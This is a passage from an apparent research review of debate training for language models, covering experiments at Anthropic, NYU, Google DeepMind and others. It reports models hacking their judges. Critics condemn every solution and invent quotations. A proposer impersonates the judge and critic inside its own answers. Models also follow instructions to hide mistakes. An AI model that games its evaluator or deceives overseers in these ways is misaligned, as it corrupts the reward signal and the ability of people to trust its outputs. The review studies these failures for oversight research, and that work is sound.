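[variance of the agent's rewards + (agent's mean − overall mean)²] / overall variance

Calculating advantages separately for each agent makes this ratio 1, and in their experiments it removed most of the spikes in the updates. In a debate with one speech per side and rewards that add up to 1, the ratio is already 1 for both roles, so this explanation does not apply. If the proposer also gives a rebuttal, it supplies two thirds of the speeches and pulls the overall mean reward towards its own. With the average rewards and standard deviation above, the critic's ratio would then be about 1.9.

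Pulici and colleagues used a different baseline for their cooperative critics. They subtracted the generators' average accuracy from a critic's correctness and doubled the result. A correct critic gains 1.33 if one generator in three was right, but nothing if all three were right. This baseline requires an answer key.

Many of these systems use the same weights for both roles, with a different prompt for each. This gives each side an opponent of similar ability, but it also trains one network to pursue opposite goals. An update that makes the critic more aggressive could make the proposer worse at checking its own solution, or better, since both tasks involve finding mistakes. Kenton and colleagues named interference between the roles as a possible drawback of sharing weights, but did not test it. They noted that separate weights would double the memory needed.

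Results from Feng and colleagues suggest that separate weights would not necessarily be more stable. On a search task with a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO reached an average score of 41.5% with shared weights but 28.0% with separate weights, because the agents with separate weights learned to stop using search. Calculating advantages separately for each agent raised the separate-weights score to 43.8%. In mathematics, neither arrangement was consistently better. All these agents had the same goal, so the comparison leaves out the conflict between roles that makes shared weights a concern in debate.

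### A judge that is noisy or hard to move

A model judge may give different verdicts when it reads the same debate twice. If it chooses one debater 60% of the time, a 0-or-1 reward based on a single verdict has a standard deviation of 0.49. Averaging eight independent verdicts, as Kenton and colleagues did, reduces this to 0.17 and lets the algorithm distinguish a speech that earns six votes from one that earns seven. The New York University researchers did something similar without repeated sampling by reading the judge's probability for each side.

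Averaging removes only random variation, so it does not help against an argument that reliably fools the judge.

A judge may also keep its initial verdict whatever the critic says. Every critique in a group then earns the same reward, which gives the critic no training signal. This may have happened when Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, as determined by known answers. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify the solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so itself. They suggested that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change, but did not determine which.

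*Qwen-AgentWorld* encountered a related problem. One of its rewards came from a judge that decided whether a predicted response could plausibly have come from a real environment. Training with this reward barely converged, mainly because the judge rejected too many good predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* also based part of its main reward on rules that checked whether a prediction was correct, so the model could not influence that part by flattering the judge. This remedy also requires an answer key.

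### Sudden collapse in other multi-turn systems

Training can also collapse after early improvement, as often happened in *RAGEN* (2025) with models trained on simple multi-turn tasks. The models began to repeat the same reasoning whatever the situation, a pattern the paper calls the "Echo Trap". As the responses become alike, so do their rewards, which leaves the algorithm little information for recovering. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search and write reports, lists invalid responses and exploding gradients among the other symptoms of collapse.

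The choice of algorithm affects the risk of collapse, but not consistently. In *RAGEN*, a method with a value model collapsed later than GRPO on two tasks, but GRPO was more stable on a third. Both methods succeeded on the shopping task. Li and colleagues saw GRPO collapse abruptly on the same task, most often with models that reasoned at length. Small differences in model and settings may determine whether a run collapses.

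These were single models acting in fixed environments, so collapse can happen without an opponent. But their tasks often required many more actions than the two or three speeches in a typical debate, and some included moves the model could not undo. A short debate should be easier to train on in this respect.

### Which difficulties appeared in debate

Kenton and colleagues give the clearest report of unstable debate training. For stability, they cut the learning rate to a quarter of the value they used for a single player, which made debate slower to reach its best accuracy. They did not publish a comparison at the higher rate, so it is unclear how bad the instability was or whether a smaller cut would have been enough.

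The researchers checked for cycling by testing each role at different points in training against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through the run and the critic until about 25%, and then both levelled off with no clear cycles. When strategies cycle, as in matching pennies, a player's next strategy always does better than its current one against the opponent's current strategy, however long play continues. The levelling off is therefore evidence against cycling, although it comes from one run with a reduced learning rate and a limit on the length of critiques.

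| Difficulty | Evidence from debate training |
|---|---|
| Credit assignment | Expected; no published run compares shared credit with credit for individual speeches |
| Instability with two learners | Reported by Kenton and colleagues, but not measured |
| Endless cycling | Tested in one run, with no clear sign of it |
| Interference from shared weights | Suggested, but not tested |
| Unequal roles | Observed; critics overwhelmed the judge when they had no word limit |
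| Noisy or stubborn judge | Observed as slow learning; the cause is uncertain |

Credit assignment may have mattered less in practice than in theory. In Anthropic's 2023 run, each debater gave only one speech, so the problem did not arise. The mathematics team gave all of a debater's speeches the same credit, and its proposer still improved. Unequal roles and unreliable judges caused more visible problems, and better credit assignment would not have solved either.

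Technical difficulty therefore partly explains why most debate research from 2023 to 2025 did not train the debaters. Researchers already knew that self-play could be unstable, but most studies of collapse in language models appeared in 2025 or later, too late to influence the main inference-only studies. The New York University group chose DPO because it was easy to use, which is direct evidence that difficulty affected how researchers trained debaters, though it did not stop that group from training them.

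## Experiments that trained debaters to defend an assigned side

Two groups trained debaters between 2023 and 2025 despite these difficulties: Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic in 2023 and researchers at New York University in 2024. Both groups hid a story from the judge and told each debater which answer to defend. Judge accuracy rose in both experiments, but the rise at Anthropic seems to have come from training the judge. Neither experiment could show whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

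### Anthropic's run with Claude 2

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a run in which the debater and the judge both started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. The debater read a story and wrote one argument for each of two answers, without seeing the opposing argument. Software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones. Radhakrishnan trained the models on 1,586 questions and tested them on 500 others.

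One test question asked where one character, Dan, took another, Blote. The debater arguing for a time machine factory quoted a directory entry for "Time, Incorporated". The debater arguing for the correct answer, a prison, quoted Dan's remark that this was "where they do time", but the software marked that quotation as unverified. The software could reject a quotation over a harmless copying error, so a debater on the correct side could lose credit for its best evidence.

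The argument for answer A earned a reward of

z_A − z_B

where z_A and z_B are the judge's raw scores for the two answers. The argument for B earned the same amount with the opposite sign. This difference is the logarithm of the odds that the judge gives to A. If the judge is 80% sure of A, the argument for A earns ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and the argument for B loses 1.39. Radhakrishnan also rewarded arguments that scored well with a model of human preferences, but later found this extra reward unnecessary.

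While the debater trained, the judge learned to predict the correct answer from the question and the two arguments. For comparison, Radhakrishnan trained a blind judge on the same questions without the arguments.

| Training step | Judge with arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge did not improve on new questions, and the other judge's lead over it grew from 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. The other judge must therefore have learned something about reading arguments, not just which answers tend to be right.

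The debater improved too, by about 100 Elo points according to Bowman, and best-of-N sampling raised the trained debater's rating further. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought the debater was getting better at finding evidence for its side.

### Whether the debater or the judge produced the gain

Each accuracy figure for the judge with arguments is an average over debaters of different strengths, some trained for longer than others and some using best-of-N sampling. Only the judge changes from one row to the next, so the 4.6-point rise measures the judge's gain from its own training.

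Measuring the debater's contribution requires holding the judge fixed and comparing weaker debaters with stronger ones. Radhakrishnan also made this comparison and found no strong relation between the debaters' Elo rating and the judge's accuracy.

In the December 2023 talk, Bowman described the same run more favourably, saying that the system as a whole got better at finding the truth even as the debater defending the wrong answer became more effective. That is correct, but the improvement could have come from the judge learning from an answer key, with no help from the debaters. Training the debaters may still have helped indirectly, by giving the judge better arguments to practise on. Testing this would require training another judge on arguments from a debater with frozen weights, and Radhakrishnan reported no such run.

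Training the judge along with the debater eliminated a mild form of judge hacking. In initial experiments with a frozen judge, the debater picked up stylistic habits that the judge rewarded. For example, it would begin its case for a wrong answer by conceding that the right answer looked correct at first glance.

But the remedy requires known answers, and debate is meant for questions whose answers aren't known. For future work, Radhakrishnan proposed training both models on tasks with known answers, then freezing the judge and continuing to train the debater on an unfamiliar task. If the judge's accuracy rose on that task, the improvement would be due to the debater.

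### A small debater and a frozen judge

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael at New York University trained the debaters but kept the judge fixed in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Any change in the judge's accuracy during the run therefore had to come from the debaters. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts, roughly 10% of which were wrong. They never trained it on speeches from the debaters it judged.

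The debaters were small Llama 3 models trained with DPO. Each gave two speeches and could read the opponent's opening before writing the second. In tests on 433 difficult questions, one defended the correct answer and the other defended the wrong answer that human annotators had found most tempting.

Before DPO, the debater won 31% of its debates against an average version of itself from the training run. The fully trained debater won 67%, and it beat the pre-DPO version 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, or about 17 of the 433 questions. The p-value was below one in a million, so this increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

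Arnesen and colleagues found an effect that Radhakrishnan did not, possibly because their debaters improved more. Winning 82.5% of the time corresponds to a lead of about 270 Elo points, compared with the 100 or so that Bowman reported for Anthropic, though the two groups used different judges, so the ratings are not strictly comparable. Rebuttals probably don't explain the difference, because judge accuracy also rose when Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to give only one speech.

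The researchers also trained consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent. The judge believed the consultant 36% of the time before DPO and about 50% afterwards, but was no more accurate. If accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, these figures imply that the judge's belief in true and false claims rose equally, from 54% to 68% for true claims and from 18% to 32% for false ones.

### How much depends on having an opponent

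A judge who hears one consultant has less to go on than a judge who hears two debaters, so some of debate's advantage could come simply from hearing both sides. Arnesen and colleagues separated these effects with three forms of consultancy:

- In single consultancy, the ordinary kind, the judge reads the case for one answer.
- In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads the case for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two results.
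- In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's speeches.

Suppose a judge gives the right answer a probability of 80% after reading the case for it, but only 40% after reading the case for the wrong answer, which gets the other 60%. In single consultancy, the judge is right in one of the two sessions. Ensembling averages the right answer's two probabilities, (80% + 40%)/2, to get 60%, so the combined verdict is correct.

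All three forms used the same consultants, trained to win at single consultancy. The table shows averages over the whole training run. The last two columns split the questions by whether the debater, before DPO, chose the correct answer when it could pick a side.

| Format | All questions | Debater chose correctly | Debater chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
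| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beats single consultancy by 9 points, but double consultancy also beats single consultancy by 7. Most of debate's advantage therefore comes from showing the judge the evidence for both answers, which doesn't require the debaters to respond to each other or to train against an opponent.

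The remaining 2 points come almost entirely from questions that the model would have answered incorrectly. Debate leads double consultancy by 3.7 points on those questions and by only 0.3 points on the rest. A supervisor most needs help with the questions the model gets wrong, but there were only about 147 of them, so the result is only suggestive.

Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation affected the verdicts. Judges were as accurate after one speech from each side as after two, although the debaters could answer each other only in the longer format. Either the debaters weren't meaningfully refuting each other, or the judge wasn't using their refutations. Studies of untrained debaters had already found little benefit from extra rounds, and this experiment found the same for debaters whose training rewarded them for winning with their replies. The result casts doubt on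 the original proposal, which relies on one debater exposing the other's mistakes.

The one-speech experiment also gives the best evidence that competition matters during training. When each side speaks only once, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge and differ only in how the speakers trained. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start of training, but in the second half was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant.

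Arnesen and colleagues suggest that debate rewards bluffing less because a judge notices an unsupported claim more easily beside a better-supported one. But the difference was not statistically significant for the final version of the consultant. Judge accuracy also tended to rise with the consultant's skill in the one-speech format, though this could have been chance. The group's preliminary experiments had found a similar rise under its consultancy baselines. The evidence that debate training helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that consultancy training does not.

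### What the debaters and consultants learned

The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before DPO. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this drop was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of what the consultant quoted repeated its first. The debater's extra quotation probably explains part of the gain in accuracy, so the gain may not fully carry over to tasks where the judge can see everything.

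Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same models, without fine-tuning it, to check whether the debaters had merely learned to persuade one particular judge. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, so the consultants' methods seem to have depended much more on the judge.

The correlation is good evidence against narrow judge hacking, but both judges came from OpenAI and could share weaknesses. It also concerns how often the models won, not how often GPT-4o reached the right verdict.

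Neither study had people judge the trained debaters. Bowman thought language models were probably a good proxy for human judges during training. Later experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest that this needs checking, because untrained debaters helped people but not most of the weaker model judges.

### What an assigned side leaves untested

In the original proposal, a model reads a question x, chooses an answer a and writes a speech y in its defence. The probability of that answer and speech together is

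π(a | x) × π(y | x, a)

When a debater chooses its own answer, the reward for winning trains both its choice and its argument. A model that keeps losing when it says 1,001 is prime learns to argue better and to stop giving that answer. If the experimenter assigns the answer, the reward directly trains only the argument. Training may still change which answer the model would choose for itself, because the same weights produce both the choice and the argument, but the reward doesn't push that choice towards the truth.

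In both experiments, half of the speeches defended a wrong answer. Each training comparison in the New York University study was between two speeches for the same side, so the model learned from the more persuasive speech whether that side's answer was true or false.

Arnesen and colleagues let the model choose a side before DPO training, and it chose correctly 66% of the time. They used this result only to sort the questions by difficulty and did not report how often the fully trained debater chose correctly.

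Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much the model would have improved if it had learned to give whichever answer the judge favoured after a debate. Out of 1,000 questions, it would start with 660 right and 340 wrong. The verdicts would correct 223 of the wrong answers and spoil about 115 of the right ones, leaving 768 right. This is a gain of almost 11 percentage points, provided the judge stayed as accurate once the model was choosing answers to win its approval.

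The real gain could be larger or smaller. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger considers a judge whose verdicts are mostly random but slightly favor the truth. Such a judge would be right in barely more than half of debates. But a model that chooses its own side could learn from many verdicts that the truth wins slightly more often, and then choose it every time. If the judge instead consistently preferred a certain kind of wrong answer, the model would learn to give that kind of answer every time. Judge accuracy with assigned sides doesn't distinguish these cases.

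Roger gave a 70% probability that a consultant trained to choose its own answer would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on the hidden-story questions, but neither group trained such a consultant. A commenter objected that a judge might accept a plausible argument that √3 is rational as readily as one that it is irrational, and could tell which was wrong only by comparing the two.

Michael replied to Roger that a model trained through debate should also choose its answer, and that the reward for winning should train that choice. The researchers had assigned sides to make their measurements easier to compare. When each side is equally likely to be correct, a judge cannot score well just by agreeing with an accurate model, so it is easier to see how much information each method gives the judge. Assigning sides also guarantees that a model defends the wrong answer, which is useful for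 testing whether a judge can resist a model trained to do so.

These are good reasons to study judges, but they leave out the result that debate training is supposed to produce. Michael acknowledged this in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, after the training study was finished, saying that the evidence so far showed supervisors becoming more accurate, while the goal was to train models to be more accurate.

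| Part of the central claim | Anthropic, 2023 | New York University, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate helps a judge | Yes, compared with a blind judge | Yes, but only 2 points more than double consultancy |
| Debate helps more as debaters grow more persuasive | No strong effect | Yes, by 4 points |
| Training improves the model's own answers | Not tested | Not tested |
| The gains survive long training | 50 steps, with the judge also training | Two rounds of DPO |
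| The trained model is honest | Not tested | Not tested |

Both runs were too short to show much about the effects of long training. Arnesen and colleagues saw signs that more training would raise judge accuracy further, but warned that stronger models might find ways to confuse the judge. Anthropic's debater found a trick that worked on a frozen judge in initial experiments, so developers cannot assume that judge hacking appears only late in training.

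## Experiments that trained a proposer against a critic

In three experiments published in 2026, one debater put forward a case and the other attacked or assessed it. In the two that used mathematics problems, the proposer chose its own answer and became more accurate than a proposer trained with the same judge but no critic. The third used much smaller models, which learned almost nothing.

### Easier mathematics and a weak judge

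The small team whose cost estimate came to about $250 per run trained two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B to debate. Its questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a public collection of competition problems. The judge in the main comparison was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. The team compared four ways of training the proposer:

- Correct answers: an answer key sets the reward, with no judge. The team expected this to be the ceiling.
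- Consultancy: the judge reads the proposer's solution and nothing else. The team expected this to be the floor.
- Short debate: a critic attacks the solution once.
- Long debate: the proposer answers the critic, and the critic then has the last word.

Accuracy on held-out questions rose in all four runs. As the team had predicted, both debate runs ended with higher accuracy than consultancy and lower accuracy than training on correct answers. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the methods when another copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B was the judge. That judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic had little to add.

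Meanwhile the critic learned to hack the judge. In the long debate with the Llama judge, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotive language, for instance by insisting that it was incomplete and did not meet the standard of a proof. The critic also learned to agree with the solution in its first speech and denounce it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. It hacked the judge that matched the debaters too, but more slowly and less completely.

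It may seem odd that the proposer kept improving while the judge got worse. Suppose the judge accepts a correct solution with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. A proposer who is right with probability q earns an average reward of

qa + (1 − q)b = b + q(a − b)

Being right more often therefore earns the proposer more reward as long as a, the chance that the judge accepts a correct solution, is larger than b, the chance that it accepts a wrong one, however small both are. Suppose the critic's attacks reduce a from 90% to 30% and b from 50% to 5%. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, judge accuracy falls from 86% to about 37%. But a correct solution is still 25 points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, compared with 40 points before. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward, so it doesn't matter that the judge now rejects most solutions. The proposer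 stops learning to be right only when the judge rejects right and wrong solutions equally often.

The team treated the result as preliminary evidence and advised against reading much into it. Each curve came from a single random seed. The team had hoped for a positive result, had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, and had put little effort into the Llama judge. The debaters' instructions also included a note about seeking the truth, and the team did not test its effect. No run used a static critic, so the experiment cannot show whether training the critic contributed anything.

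The team blamed the critic's behaviour on the game's rules. The critic always gains from a rejection, has no reason to be honest, and speaks last. A developer could penalise critics for objections that the proposer shows to be baseless, or have both sides write their final statements simultaneously. The team did not know whether these changes would keep working or whether the critic would find a new trick each time.

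### Harder mathematics at Google DeepMind

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had so far received only supervised fine-tuning. The frozen judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the capability gap opened during training. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right.

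| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.63% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.74% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.30% |

Training on correct answers beat training with the judge alone by 4.67 points, and adding a critic gained 2.11 of them:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

Kenton and colleagues report this as a 45% "performance gap recovered". The figure is imprecise because the ceiling comes from one run. Their 95% interval for that run extends down to 75.85%. The critic would have closed about 66% of the gap if the true ceiling were that low, and about 34% if it were equally far above the estimate.

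Kenton and colleagues estimated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. They treated several attempts at the same question as independent, although success on each depends largely on the question's difficulty. The four debate runs also used different word limits and prompts, while the three runs without a critic differed only in their random seed. The debate runs behaved similarly, however, so pooling them is reasonable.

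The results after the peak matter more than the two-point difference. Accuracy declined with further training when there was no critic, but levelled off near its peak when there was one. A developer who used no critic and had no answer key to show when to stop could not count on getting even the 72.63% model. This is good evidence, at least in mathematics, that debate training can improve a model's own answers and that the gain can last through continued training.

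### How to tell that a judge is being hacked

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. If TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong solutions, then

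MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The invented figures below show why this is useful. Each row covers 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Proposer's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 69 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
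| Fooled by the critic | 20 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The proposer's reward rises in one of the last two rows and falls in the other, but the MCC falls in both. In the runs without a critic, reward rose while accuracy and the MCC fell, as in the second row. With a critic, reward rose less and the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

In the runs without a critic, Alice, the proposer, learned to add commentary in the voice of the judge or of Bob, the absent critic. About 90% of Alice's solutions contained such impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

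One sample problem concerns nine letters that arrive in order on a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary always types the top letter and has finished letter 8 by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first, which leaves only the choice of which of letters 1 to 7 remain:

2⁷ = 128

But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the total is

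Σ C(7, k)(k + 2) = 704

where k runs from 0 to 7. Alice's solution went on to describe Bob finding no flaws and the judge finding the logic clean, and ended with repeated remarks about being rewarded. The judge accepted it.

When Alice trained against Bob, the impersonation did not develop, although Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps Alice had skipped or not justified. In one debate, Alice minimised an expression by assuming that a sum could reach a particular value. Bob objected, in fewer than 100 words, that a cubic equation which needed three positive roots would then have only one real root. The judge checked the objection and rejected the solution. The 2018 proposal was based on the hope that a critic would direct a weaker judge in this way to the one place where an argument fails.

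Bob also learned to quibble, for example about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These objections sometimes won one or two of the eight votes but rarely a majority. In one sample that Kenton and colleagues classify as a failed bluff, Bob attacked how an edge case was handled in a problem about three logarithms that form a geometric sequence. Alice's algebra gave x = 64 and x = 1/4. The second value makes the terms −2, 0 and 0, which do not fit every textbook's definition of a geometric sequence, so a bluff can be hard to distinguish from a pedantic objection.

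One prompt told Bob to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and another told Bob to give the strongest evidence against Alice. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Both prompts eventually led to the same behaviour because Bob was rewarded only for defeating Alice.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depend on a length limit that is not part of the original idea. In preliminary runs without it, Bob's critiques grew much longer and Bob soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. Kenton and colleagues add in their post about the work that accuracy collapsed in such runs. This is expected from the formula above, because once the judge rejects nearly everything, a correct solution earns hardly more than a wrong one.

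The researchers therefore limited Bob's visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and Bob lost reward in proportion to any excess. Bob could still think privately at any length. All three limits worked, although at 150 words Bob wrote more aggressively, used bold text and occasionally dominated the game. Alice's accuracy still remained stable. The experiments do not show how far above 150 words the limit could be raised before training broke down.

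A limit that stops Bob from overwhelming the judge may also stop him from explaining a subtle error. Some mathematical mistakes take more than 150 words to describe, and many flaws in a long research report or a large program would too. Kenton and colleagues concede that this is a serious drawback, but they believe debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless the developer restricts them.

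They are less troubled by a dishonest critic than the 2018 paper might suggest. Their post compares Bob to a defence attorney, who has to argue the case as strongly as possible however weak it is. Only Alice's first answer matters after training, so in their view the protocol can work as intended even if Bob lies, as long as his false objections make Alice write better solutions. Even so, they were disappointed that Bob used capital letters and claimed to have found catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

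The comparison with an attorney leaves out the fact that Alice and Bob share weights in this experiment, so the model that a developer deploys as Alice has also been rewarded for bluffing as Bob. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will prevent errors in a model's rewards from teaching it to cheat, which it might then do in other situations. But the rewards for Bob's successful bluffs are also errors of this kind. The experiment measured whether Alice's answers were right, but not whether training made the model more or less honest outside the debate.

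### Weaker judges and dishonest instructions

Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This judge could hardly solve the problems unaided. They tested it with no critic, with one critique, and with a critique followed by a rebuttal from Alice. Without a critic, Alice hacked the weakened judge faster than the normal one. One critique kept the judge's MCC more stable and made Alice more accurate, and adding the rebuttal improved both further. With the rebuttal, Alice became almost as accurate as with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal had not helped the normal judge.

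The speeches were poor. Facing the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Alice used capital letters and made accusations of her own in her rebuttals. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in the three-speech format. An extra round can evidently make the reward more accurate even when neither debater argues in good faith, though it is unclear how.

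In another test, the researchers told Alice to hide a subtle mistake and give a wrong final answer. Early in training, Alice obeyed, at times clumsily. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, Alice ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as in the ordinary runs. The gains from using a critic also persisted.

This is weaker evidence about dishonest models than it may seem. Alice also recovered without a critic, so much of the recovery came from the judge's reward rather than from debate. Training can also easily override a prompt when every reward favors the opposite behavior. Kenton and colleagues call the experiment a mild stress test and leave models that have learned to deceive for later work.

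They also ran a version with a weakened judge and dishonest instructions for both Alice and Bob. Bob was told to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. Alice's peak accuracy was roughly the same as in debates without such instructions, but the judge performed worse. The reward corrected the dishonesty of Alice, the proposer, but not that of Bob, the critic, who kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training.

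### Variations that did not help

Several simpler ideas failed to improve on the runs without a critic. In one, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and rewarded the better one. Alice hacked this judge faster than before, because it often chose between solutions for reasons other than correctness. In another, Alice had to write short numbered steps, which lowered the peak and sped up the decline that followed. Allowing the debate to end in a draw did not help. Adding an adversary therefore seems to help in a way that changing the format does not.

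Kenton and colleagues also tried frozen critics, found that they did no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The evidence is thin because the runs were preliminary, the paper gives no figures for them, and they used models behind an API, so the frozen critics may have differed from the trained one in other ways too. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, a static critic did about as well as an optimised one.

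The researchers also don't know why accuracy levelled off below the ceiling. One possible reason is that the task allows Alice's final answer to be right by luck even when Bob shows that one of her steps is wrong. The judge then has to work out the answer independently, because checking the disputed step isn't enough.

### Prover-estimator debate

The third training experiment used a different game, prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to fix a weakness in earlier protocols where Alice breaks a claim into smaller claims and Bob picks one to dispute. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which contains a mistake that neither debater can find. Bob may know that the conclusion is false but has only a 1% chance of picking the bad step, so Alice wins 99% of the time. Researchers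 call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose spontaneously in Barnes's earlier debate experiments.

Prover-estimator debate gives Bob a different job:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks the answer into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low.
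4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

In the example, Bob can rate every step at 99%. Alice does not know where the mistake is either, so she cannot point to a step where that rating is clearly wrong. Bob can still argue that the conclusion is false, because one bad step in a hundred is enough to break the argument, so Alice no longer gains by hiding a flaw that nobody can find.

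But Bob could treat an honest argument of 100 correct steps in the same way, and Alice would gain very little by showing that a step rated 99% is certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for stable arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps. If Alice cannot find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects it. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since an honest Bob still wins on average against a dishonest Alice. Bob also needs only about as much computation as Alice.

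These guarantees apply to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then plays the best response to it. As with the other formal results, training may not reach the equilibrium. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected the definition of stability that had caused an error in an earlier version's main theorem.

### A small test of the estimator game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The prover and the estimator could both read the passage, and they began as separate copies of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Stronger models, including GPT-5 mini, stood in for the human judge and labelled the subclaims true or false.

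The estimator learned from those labels through the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth, where lower is better. Giving 0.8 to a true claim scores 0.04, while giving 0.5 to any claim scores 0.25. The prover learned by reinforcement learning, earning rewards for finding subclaims the estimator had misjudged and for breaking claims down in ways that led to correct answers.

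Guan and Hou's prover hardly changed during training. Its KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved a model from its starting point, stayed almost flat. Its average reward was mostly negative and showed no lasting rise. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement. Guan and Hou themselves observe that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. Their abstract says that the agents converged to "degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or settled into debates that conveyed nothing. The measurements do not support so strong a description, because a prover that has hardly changed has not converged to any strategy.

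The small scale of the experiment helps explain this. Training ran for up to 100 iterations and updated the prover only on every fifth, so at most 20 times. A penalty also kept the prover close to the original model. A 3-billion-parameter version did no better. The 8-billion-parameter version showed the same fluctuations over 120 iterations, which took four days and allowed about 24 prover updates.

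The models also lacked the skills the game requires. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the original claim or with each other, and the estimator kept answering close to 50% even though it had the passage. The untrained system sometimes received a perfect Brier score of zero, but only because the estimator had failed to give a valid probability.

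Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, meaning that the incentives in the theory do not translate into something gradient descent can learn. They may be right, but their experiment cannot rule out the simpler explanation that the models were too weak and trained too little. They list small models, limited computing and shallow debates among their limitations, and they did not measure obfuscation. The result is a useful warning that the game is hard to set up, but it provides almost no evidence on whether a capable prover and estimator would become honest.

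### Why the studies seem to disagree

| | Mathematics team | Kenton and colleagues | Guan and Hou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Competition problems that the model could mostly solve already | Harder competition problems | Questions about long passages |
| Trained model | 30 billion parameters, small adapters only | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class, all weights | 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters |
| Source of the reward | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the debater | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Labels from stronger models |
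| Amount of training | One seed per method | Several runs, continued after accuracy levelled off | 20 to 24 prover updates |
| Limit on the critic | 768 tokens per speech | 50 to 150 words | Gives probabilities |
| Main measures | Proposer accuracy, judge accuracy | Proposer accuracy, MCC | Brier score, prover reward |

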